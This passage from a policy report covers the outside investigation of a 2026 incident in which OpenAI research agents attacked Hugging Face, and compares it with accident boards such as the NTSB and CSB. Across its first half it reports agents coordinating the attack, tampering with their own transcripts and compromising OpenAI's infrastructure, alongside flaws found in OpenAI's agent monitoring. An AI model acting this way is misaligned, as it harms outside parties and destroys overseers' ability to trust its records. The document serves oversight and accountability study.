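The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, and OpenAI supplied more several times. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. Relying on requests is a weakness because investigators have to know or guess that a record exists before they can ask for it.

Interviews partly make up for this. METR interviewed nine researchers in some depth, and they gave their impressions of the agents' behaviour and explained how OpenAI had assembled the datasets. But none of the seven questions concerned management decisions, such as who had approved the tests and with what safeguards.

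The investigators also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, but it means investigators cannot replay the incident unless the developer agrees to run the model again in isolation under supervision.

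The time OpenAI gave the investigators mattered just as much. They could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, The Indian Express reported, and OpenAI at first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice. The team used AI to help with the work and stayed until ten at night. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days and that they didn't learn how the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

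The original agreement provided for only one visit, after which the investigators could not yet draw confident conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing later visits, which greatly improved the report, but the agreement did not require it to do so.

OpenAI also controlled the speed of the analysis. It initially let the investigators' AI agents process up to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them all once would take about two hours and 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The third visit lasted two days, and reading the transcripts a dozen times would have taken more than 32 hours at the first limit.

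### Payment and equipment

METR does not accept payment from developers for this kind of assessment, but it accepts free use of their models, and in this case it received about $400,000 of credits. METR had announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it hardly needed the credits to survive. The form of the support probably mattered more than the amount, because the credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack.

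A developer that lends investigators its own computers can better protect its secrets, but it could in principle also see which files they open and what they search for. This could reveal that they suspect a particular manager or team before they want the company to know. If investigators have to use the developer's machines, the agreement should specify who may read the activity logs.

### Redactions and the right to publish

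METR and Redwood secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark the redactions, and the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is a good approach because readers can see how serious the gaps are without learning what was removed, though they have to trust METR's judgement of what is important.

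METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. A paraphrase can preserve the gist of an agent's reasoning but lose the wording that an outsider would need to decide whether the agent was deceptive or confused. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, which the seven questions already covered poorly.

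OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response METR made corrections and revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarizes Reuters reporting, says OpenAI made such changes itself, but METR says the investigators made them. Letting a company correct factual errors is sensible, but changes of emphasis are harder to assess because METR does not list them.

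The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They admit in a footnote that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

The investigators deserve credit for the admission, but readers cannot tell which judgement calls it concerns. It gives more reason to doubt the report's tone, and how hard the investigators fought particular redactions, than to doubt its figures. Someone else with access to the data could recount the agents on the message board, which the report estimates at 1,200, but no comparable data would show whether the investigators had decided to describe a safeguard's failure more gently.

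METR's dealings with Anthropic are some evidence that a developer will tolerate criticism. In May 2026 Anthropic published METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this catastrophic risk was very low. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much wider access. But the May review assessed a written argument, and a developer facing lawsuits over a real attack may be less tolerant.

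METR's earlier work for developers creates another possible conflict. On 26 June it published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release, and a month later it was investigating what that model had done. Nothing in the report suggests the earlier work influenced the findings, and Sol ran only a small share of the attacking agents. Still, an evaluator that later investigates a model's failure may have to report that it missed a warning sign itself. Aviation's independence rule guards against much the same problem.

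### The critics and the replies

Buck Shlegeris is the chief executive of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of the three investigators. In an article in The Indian Express, he says the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure is probably more important for understanding how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

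He is probably right about severity, because agents that can administer the developer's systems may be able to alter the records and controls that everyone else relies on. The week of the attack was a reasonable place to start for understanding how the agents began to cooperate. The better objection is that the agreement did not provide for an outside investigation of the rest.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that AI companies can give outsiders access to their systems, since outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. This is a good answer to the claim that trade secrets make deep access impossible. It is weaker against METR and Redwood, because nuclear and aircraft investigators can usually rely on legal powers.

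Commenters on an online forum objected that the team was too small, that it could not experiment on the main model, and that it had used a participant in the attack to analyse the evidence. One argued that the report should not be called independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the team back. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first data proved inadequate.

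The report contains a lot that embarrasses OpenAI, including the finding that agents had tampered with their own transcripts, so it would be wrong to treat it as the company's version of events. The point about future invitations is stronger because the investigators concede it.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers into its offices and supported publication of their report. The company called the collaboration "an important precedent for the industry" and promised to use what it had learned to improve its support for future investigations. It did not explain in this reply why it had excluded the later compromise.

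The investigators' case for accepting the invitation is largely about timing. OpenAI was still investigating, so its staff could answer questions and collect more data as their own understanding developed. They gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts that METR could not have obtained any other way that summer. Because AI records can disappear quickly, an early visit on poor terms may produce more than a late one on good terms. An agreement could offer both advantages by starting with a few urgent questions and guaranteeing a broader second phase.

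### How other agreements compare

OpenAI was negotiating other kinds of access at the same time. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported the terms on 22 October. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page private report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it redacted. The evaluators said they had not intended the pilot to provide full public transparency, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

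Such terms may be acceptable for a test meant to help a company find weaknesses before an attacker does. They would be a poor model for investigating an incident that has harmed people outside the company, because the public could not tell whether the account was complete or heavily cut.

Anthropic announced a much more open agreement with METR in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices.

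| Term | Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI monitoring pilot | Anthropic–METR agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | In place by 15 October 2026 |
| Outside staff | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from METR, one from Redwood | Six from METR |
| Subject | Seven questions about 26 June to 13 July | OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices |
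| Access | Data on request, and conversations with nine researchers | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Working conditions | Logs readable only in OpenAI's offices | An escort on site, and OpenAI devices that never left it | Anthropic hardware and office space |
| Publication | A 91-page report | A broad summary of a 61-page private report | Assessments published without prior approval |
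| Redactions | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms; METR could state whether important information was missing | Sensitive information; the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions | Narrowly defined categories; METR can question redactions publicly without revealing the content |

The Anthropic agreement removes several of the problems METR had at OpenAI. Investigators with standing access to internal systems can look for records without having to guess what to request, and they may already be there when something fails. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But the agreement excludes model architecture, which investigators could need to examine if a model's design helped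 cause a failure.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. METR's experience of trying to read 1,300 transcripts suggests he has a point about the workload. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR relies on Anthropic continuing to honour a voluntary agreement.

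Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Those in the lowest do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the lowest tier, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review, so SecureBio is judging the work of the company that will decide whether to move it up a tier.

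### The dispute over publication rights

Publication rights were still in dispute only days before the announcement. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence".

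Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms of its monitoring pilot had been stricter.

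Developers have secrets worth protecting. Reuters reported that they were worried about evaluators taking information to rivals, and that the parties had discussed having company staff watch evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Employees may be less candid with a company observer in the room, and a ban on simultaneous work could make qualified evaluators harder to find, because few organisations have the expertise. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access.

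Some earlier agreements gave evaluators more freedom. The companies that took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the public report, although METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. RBC-Ukraine reports that more than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

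### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessment protocols cover several subjects that had caused difficulty earlier in the year, including changes of scope, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

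Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings.

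Depending on the project, the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, the kinds of records that METR lacked when it tried to explain the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI decides what each evaluation needs, and the assessors get less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge because access is limited in this way. None of the four projects, as ITPro describes them, is an investigation of how agents compromised OpenAI's own systems in July.

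## Legal powers of accident boards and public inquiries

METR and Redwood could study the Hugging Face attack only on terms that OpenAI accepted. An accident board with statutory powers can enter a company's premises uninvited, take charge of the evidence and ask a court to enforce its demands. The NTSB, which investigated the Uber collision in Tempe, has an unusually complete set of these powers.

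### The NTSB's powers in order of use

Investigators first need jurisdiction, the legal authority to examine a particular event. Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the NTSB to investigate every accident involving a civil aircraft. Other kinds of transport have thresholds. A pipeline accident qualifies if it kills someone, causes substantial property damage or significantly harms the environment. The Board selects which highway accidents to investigate, and it chose to investigate the Tempe collision. It can also investigate any other transport accident that it decides is catastrophic or involves a recurring problem. Congress therefore does not have to amend the law whenever a new kind of vehicle crashes, but the accident must still be related to transport.

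The NTSB's investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies, except in marine cases. The Board must let other agencies participate where appropriate, but they cannot help decide the probable cause. This exclusion matters most in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the aircraft and supervises the airlines. Other agencies may still run their own inquiries and question witnesses directly. If the Attorney General tells the Board that an intentional crime may have caused the accident, the Board must give priority to the FBI, although it may continue investigating.

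The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section allows an NTSB employee who shows credentials and a written notice to enter the accident site and "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation". The employee may also inspect any related record or facility during reasonable hours. In 2018, Congress specified that these records include electronic ones.

The law also protects the evidence before investigators arrive. Nobody may move an aircraft involved in an accident, or property on board, except as the NTSB's regulations allow. Those regulations make the operator responsible for preserving the wreckage, the recorders and the maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody. They also give the NTSB the first right of access to wreckage, according to FindLaw. The duty to preserve evidence applies from the moment of the accident, so it does not depend on an investigator knowing what to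 ask for.

Only the Board may decide how to test the evidence, who does the testing and who watches, so a manufacturer cannot insist on examining a broken part in its own laboratory. Since May 2024 the Board has also been able to require manufacturers, operators and suppliers to hand over recorders, the information needed to read them, and the design data it needs for its own simulations. METR had no such power when it wanted to experiment on the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

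The Board can use subpoenas to get evidence that inspection does not produce. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code allows it to hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and summon people and documents from anywhere in the United States. However, the Board cannot punish a company that ignores a subpoena. It has to sue in a federal district court, which may order the company to comply and treat disobedience as contempt. A company can therefore gain time by litigating, even if it expects to lose.

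Separate penalties protect the wreckage. Anyone who knowingly removes, conceals or withholds part of an aircraft involved in an accident can go to prison for up to ten years. The civil penalty for breaking the preservation rules is much weaker. Congress set it at up to $1,000 for each day of violation, a small sum for a large manufacturer.

The NTSB must publish a report on every accident it investigates. It may disclose trade secrets to protect health and safety, but must first notify the company and let it comment. OpenAI's agreement with METR left the decision about disclosure to OpenAI. But the NTSB cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department. The Secretary may refuse them but must give detailed reasons.

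### The party system

An investigator who has seized a damaged valve may still not know what an undamaged one looks like. The NTSB has only a few hundred staff and cannot employ specialists in every aircraft, engine and train, so it uses the party system to bring in experts from the companies involved.

The NTSB chooses parties to the investigation from organisations whose employees, products or activities were involved in the accident and which can supply suitable technical staff. After an airliner crash, these might include the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers and the pilots' union. The FAA also takes part. The parties' experts join working groups on subjects such as engines or flight recorders, each led by an NTSB specialist. They help examine the evidence and check the group's factual notes, and each party may submit its own proposed findings. NTSB staff write the analysis,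 and the Board's members vote on the probable cause.

The Board does not accept lawyers, insurers or people representing claimants as party representatives. Parties must agree to follow its instructions and not to release investigative information without permission. If a party breaks the rules, the Board can restrict its role or remove it.

The system has two main advantages. A manufacturer's engineers can explain a part's design in an afternoon, while outsiders might need weeks to work it out from drawings. They also learn about a defect as soon as the investigators do, so the company can start inspecting or grounding other aircraft long before the final report.

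But this arrangement also creates a serious conflict of interest. The companies most likely to face lawsuits see the evidence early, while injured passengers and bereaved families have no place in the working groups. An expert may be able to protect an employer just by not mentioning an earlier fault that nobody else in the room knows about. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a RAND study for the NTSB, concluded that the conflict was inherent in the system and recommended that the Board make more use of independent experts.

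The Board's control of testing limits the problem, and so does rivalry between the parties. An airline and the pilots' union both have good reason to challenge an aircraft manufacturer that blames the pilots. That check would be weaker after an AI failure in which one company had trained the model, run the test and stored the logs. In the Hugging Face case, the victim might have provided some of that check, since it had skilled staff and its own records.

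### Boeing's missing record

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 shortly after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. Everyone on board survived. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier.

Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards and coming loose. If they had been in place, they would have damaged the area around their holes, but the NTSB's laboratory found no such damage. Investigators traced the problem to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, where workers had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair nearby rivets. A photograph that Boeing employees had texted showed the plug back in position, with bolts missing from the three visible places.

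The NTSB wanted to know who had opened and closed the plug, and what instructions they had followed. Boeing's procedures required staff to create a record whenever they removed such a part. On 6 March the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not supplied this record or the names of the 25 people on its door team. Boeing replied that it had named some employees early in the investigation, and it supplied the full list soon after the hearing. It also said that if staff had not documented the removal, it would have no record to share.

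A week later Homendy wrote to the committee that the NTSB still did not know who had done the work. Boeing had told the Board that it could find no record of the work and that the factory's security video had been overwritten. The company normally kept video for 30 days. The work was finished by about 19 September, so the footage would have expired around 19 October. That was eleven weeks before the accident, so even a court order issued on the night it happened would have been too late to preserve the video.

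Boeing did have the names. The NTSB could have subpoenaed the list, but public criticism in front of senators was quicker. A long delay in supplying something so simple also makes it harder for outsiders to believe a company when it says another record does not exist.

Investigators used physical evidence, messages, photographs and interviews to make up for the missing record, and could explain the failure without identifying the individuals responsible. In June 2025 the Board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight in following the process for removing parts. That process was supposed to make sure that somebody recorded the removal and put the bolts back, so the missing record became part of the explanation. Only one member of the door team had removed such a plug before, and that person was on holiday when the work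 took place.

The case also strained the party system. In June 2024 a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters, and the NTSB said the company had released unauthorised information and speculated about possible causes. The Board cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators were producing, subpoenaed the company for a hearing that August, and barred it from questioning other participants there. But it let Boeing remain a party, probably because investigators still needed the company's engineers.

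### Transocean and the limits of jurisdiction

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) was modelled on the NTSB and has similar powers. It investigates releases of dangerous substances into the air. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, the rig's owner argued that the CSB had no right to investigate.

The CSB served five subpoenas on the owner, Transocean, between November 2010 and April 2011, seeking written answers and records, including everything the company's own investigation team had collected. On 12 October 2011 Transocean said it would not comply, according to the Southern District of Texas's order in *United States of America vs. Transocean Deepwater Drilling Inc* (2013). The government sued on the CSB's behalf.

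American courts apply a fairly lenient test to an agency's subpoena. The agency must have legal authority for it, the information must be reasonably relevant, and the demand must not be unreasonably broad or burdensome. The government can usually meet its initial burden with a simple sworn statement, and the company must then show what is wrong with the subpoena. Transocean challenged the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) on the first requirement, legal authority.

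Congress gave the CSB power to investigate releases from a "stationary source". Transocean argued that the rig was a vessel, and that its thrusters were constantly moving it to stay over the well. In *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, a two-to-one majority of the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals treated the whole installation as stationary. Judge Reavley (2014) wrote for the majority that the purpose of the thrusters was to keep the rig in place. The rig had been there for about two months, connected by roughly 5,000 feet of pipe to equipment on the seabed.

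Transocean also argued that the CSB could not investigate any marine oil spill. The law barred the CSB from investigating "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate", and Transocean read the words after the comma as merely adding that such spills belonged to the NTSB. The court read "which" as "that", so the CSB was excluded only from spills within the NTSB's jurisdiction. The court also accepted that the CSB was investigating the gas and the explosion, which had come before the oil spill.

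The courts found that this spill was outside the NTSB's jurisdiction. The rig was about 50 miles offshore, beyond the 12-nautical-mile limit of US territorial waters. It was Swiss-owned and flew the flag of the Marshall Islands, so it was not a US vessel. It had also been drilling, not carrying people or goods. If Transocean had won, neither of the two specialist accident boards could have investigated the disaster, although the Coast Guard and the Interior Department had their own authority to do so.

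Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched "stationary" beyond its ordinary meaning. She wrote that calling a vessel a stationary source was "like holding a pig is a pony", and pointed out that a swimmer treading water stays in roughly the same place but is still moving. Her point about the language was reasonable, and the majority conceded that it might have agreed with Transocean about the comma if it had read the sentence in isolation. The majority's reading makes better sense of the law as a whole, because Congress had also told the CSB not to pass over releases that killed or seriously injured members of the public, but the wording was unclear enough for a well-funded company to argue about it for years.

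The district court ordered Transocean to comply in March 2013. The appeals court refused to suspend that order in July, by which time the company had been resisting for nearly three years, according to ISHN's *Transocean ordered to turn over subpoenaed documents to CSB* (2013). The appeals court ruled on the appeal itself in September 2014. The full court later declined to rehear the case, Moure-Eraso said in *Statement by CSB Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso Regarding the Federal Appeals Court Action*, noting that other companies, including BP, had cooperated. The CSB finished the last volumes of its report in April 2016, six years after the explosion.

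More than 17 months passed between Transocean's refusal and the first court order. The delay did less damage than it might have, because other investigations and lawsuits gave Transocean strong reasons to keep its documents. Computer logs that are kept only briefly would be more likely to be lost in a delay that long.

### The Post Office Horizon inquiry

British public inquiries usually examine one event or scandal and then close. A minister may set one up informally or under the Inquiries Act 2005, but the chair can compel evidence only under the Act. The Post Office inquiry began without that power and gained it partway through.

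Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, could show shortfalls in branch accounts when no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

In September 2020 the UK government set up a non-statutory inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon IT system under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge. The inquiry could invite people to give evidence but not compel them, which was partly why the main campaign group for subpostmasters refused to take part. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 former subpostmasters. The government then converted the inquiry into a statutory one from 1 June, under section 15 of the Inquiries Act 2005, and widened its terms of reference.

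The conversion gave Williams these powers:

- Under section 17 he could take evidence on oath.
- Under section 21 he could order people to attend, provide written statements or produce documents.
- Under section 36 he could ask the High Court to enforce an order.

Section 35 makes it a crime in Britain to disobey a section 21 order without a reasonable excuse, or to deliberately suppress or alter relevant evidence. The penalty is a fine of up to £1,000, a short prison sentence or both. An American accident board, by contrast, has to obtain a court order before a refusal can be punished as contempt. A British inquiry cannot require anyone to produce material that a civil court could not demand, such as confidential legal advice. It also cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, although the chair need not avoid a finding just because readers might infer liability from it.

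Inquiries normally start with a written request and issue formal orders only if needed. This did not work well with the Post Office. In July 2023 it emerged that its searches might have missed thousands of relevant documents. Williams, the inquiry's chair, had to postpone the evidence of Gareth Jenkins, a former Fujitsu engineer who had been an important prosecution witness. Williams criticised the failures and said future requests to the Post Office would carry the threat of criminal punishment.

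Some of these failures came from poor searching. The Post Office, for example, had used search terms that were too narrow and mishandled apparent duplicates. A threat of prosecution can make an organisation take more care, but its own staff and lawyers still decide where to look. The Inquiries Act gives a chair no power to enter an office and search the files, whereas an NTSB investigator may inspect records in person. That difference matters when an organisation has millions of documents and little idea of what is in them.

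Some records may have been destroyed years earlier. In August 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes of a conference call about problems with Horizon. His written advice survived, so investigators had evidence that somebody might have destroyed the minutes, but they could not learn from it everything the minutes had contained.

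The inquiry's power to compel witnesses did bring former executives and engineers to testify in public. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, answered questions for three days in May 2024, and Jenkins finally gave evidence that June. Several senior witnesses said they could not remember important events. The inquiry could check such answers against emails written at the time, so the documents mattered at least as much as the testimony. In July 2025, Williams published the first volume of his report, which covered the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation.

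### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States tried investigating computer security failures with a board that could not compel anyone to provide evidence. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board within the Department of Homeland Security by executive order in 2021. Its members were senior officials and security experts from private companies, who all had other jobs. Like the NTSB, it was supposed to explain failures without assigning blame.

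The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known review concerned Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen digital signing key to forge login credentials for the company's email service and read the messages of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, at 22 organisations. The Board reported in April 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

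The Board also found that Microsoft, which cooperated throughout the review, did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 the company had said that the key had probably leaked in a file created when a computer crashed. It had no evidence that such a file contained the key, but corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

This is the best evidence that a board can do good work without subpoenas. But Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the government and had strong reasons to cooperate, so the review does not show what a company with weaker reasons would do. A subpoena also could not have established how Microsoft lost the key, because Microsoft did not know and had not kept some of the logs that might have shown how.

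#### The proposal for subpoenas

A year before the Microsoft report, the Department of Homeland Security had asked Congress to put the Board on a statutory footing and let it issue subpoenas. The draft law, CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, set out a gradual procedure:

1. The chair asks an organisation or person for documents or testimony.
2. If the response is deficient, two-thirds of the federal members voting must approve a subpoena. Members from private companies may recommend one but not deliberate or vote on it.
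3. If the recipient disobeys, the Attorney General may sue, and a court may punish continued defiance as contempt.

Companies would have had a good reason to answer at the first stage. Material they provided voluntarily, even in response to a request, would have been exempt from freedom-of-information laws, and regulators could not have used it to take action against the company that supplied it. Material obtained by subpoena would not have had those protections. The bill would also have let the Board use an existing law that lets officials tell communications and cloud companies to preserve records while the officials seek a formal order. Because logs in this field expire quickly, that power might have been more useful than the subpoena.

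At a January 2024 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), three witnesses disagreed about whether the board should have subpoena power. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, thought it premature because the government was still writing rules that would require companies to report cyber incidents, and these might provide enough information. He also worried that subpoenas would damage cooperation, and that companies might suspect their competitors of influencing them.

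Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, replied that subpoenas are a routine investigative tool. He compared the incident reports to the label on a folder and the Board's work to the papers inside. His comparison answers Miller's point about reporting rules, because a notice of an intrusion rarely includes the reason the defences failed.

Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, took a position between those of the other two witnesses. She opposed giving subpoena power to the Board in its current form, but thought an independent board with full-time investigators should have it. If the NTSB worked like the Board, she said, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive would be investigating crashes. When a senator asked what obstacles the Board had met without subpoenas, none of the three witnesses named a company that had refused it.

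Wheeler's order of priorities seems right. Excluding private-sector members from the vote would reduce the conflict of interest, but those members would still read the subpoenaed material. Full-time investigators would also be more likely than part-time members with demanding jobs to have time to follow up a disappointing answer.

#### The removal of its members

Congress had not passed the bill when Donald Trump returned to office. On 20 January 2025 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security dismissed everyone serving on the department's advisory committees, including the Board. He said the decision was part of a commitment to eliminate the misuse of resources. The Board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and the dismissals stopped its work.

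A subpoena power would not have prevented this. A statute setting fixed terms might have helped but would not have been a guarantee. Federal law allows the President to remove NTSB members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet Trump dismissed the Board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without publicly giving such a reason. Brown sued. The NTSB kept operating because it had other members, its own staff and investigations it was legally required to carry out.

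### Which powers mattered most

The four cases differ too much to rank every power, but they do suggest that the subpoena gets more attention than it deserves.

| Feature | NTSB | CSB | UK statutory inquiry | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Statute | Statute, once a minister decides to use it | Executive order |
| Subject | Transport accidents | Releases of dangerous substances into the air | Whatever the minister's terms of reference cover | Significant cyber incidents |
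| Power to compel evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result of refusal | Lawsuit, then possible contempt | Lawsuit, then possible contempt | Possible prosecution or High Court enforcement | None |
| Who can end an investigation early | Mainly the Board | Mainly the Board | The minister, who must give Parliament reasons | The administration |

An accident board most needs a secure legal basis, because it loses its other powers if it is abolished. Jurisdiction is nearly as important. Transocean delayed the CSB for years by disputing its jurisdiction, even though the company lost on every point the courts decided. A board for a fast-changing industry would invite similar disputes if its founding law listed particular machines. The NTSB's power to investigate any transport accident it considers catastrophic is safer, although even that did not cover Deepwater Horizon.

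In the first days after an accident, a duty to preserve evidence probably matters more than the power to compel people to hand it over, especially when the evidence is digital. Investigators can wait for a judge to approve a subpoena as long as whoever holds the records must keep them in the meantime. But a duty that begins with the accident would not have saved Boeing's factory video or the minutes that Clarke heard had been shredded. The law would have had to require people to create and keep those records during ordinary work, as it does for flight recorders.

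The right to inspect records directly helps investigators whether a company is disorganised or dishonest. The Post Office's late disclosures are the clearest example. Investigators who can examine the files themselves do not have to rely on the company's search terms, though they may need its engineers to explain what they find.

Subpoenas are still important because most companies cooperate most of the time, and they may do so more readily when they know that a refusal could end in court. This effect is hard to measure because there is no lawsuit when the threat works. Microsoft's conduct shows that commercial and political pressure can sometimes have the same effect, but an investigator cannot count on it.

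Even with the power to compel evidence, investigators cannot obtain information that a witness has forgotten or a company never had. Boeing had no record to produce because nobody had made one, and Microsoft could not explain a theft that it did not understand. In such cases, investigators have to work out what happened from other evidence, as the NTSB did in the Boeing case from four undamaged bolt holes and a photograph in a text message. Compulsion may also make people more guarded, which is why accident boards often combine it with protection for witnesses.

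## What authorities can demand from AI developers

No authority in the EU or the United States has the full powers of an accident investigation board over AI developers. Some laws require developers to report certain incidents but give the officials who receive the reports no right to ask follow-up questions. Others let officials demand almost any document, but mainly to check whether a company has broken a rule.

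The table shows what each authority can compel after an AI incident as of December 2026, including under laws that have passed but do not apply yet.

| Authority | Law | Incident report | Answers and documents | Model access and source code | Entry to premises | Sworn testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for models alone | No |
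| National authorities in the EU | AI Act, rules for high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but source code only as a last resort | Yes | Depends on national law |
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| New York and Illinois agencies | RAISE Act (from January 2027) and SB 315 | Yes | No follow-up specified | None specified | None specified | None specified |
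| California Attorney General | General investigative powers | No | Yes | Source code, as a document | No | Yes |
| Federal Trade Commission | FTC Act | Only if it orders one | Yes | Source code, as a document | No | Yes |
| Congressional committees | Subpoena power | No | Yes | Source code, as a document | No | Yes |

A subpoena can cover source code because source code is a record. To replay a failure, investigators would need the developer to run the model for them, and it is much less clear that a subpoena could compel that.

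### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI models and another for AI systems, meaning products that use a model. Developers such as OpenAI fall mainly under the rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

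Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Since then it has had these powers:

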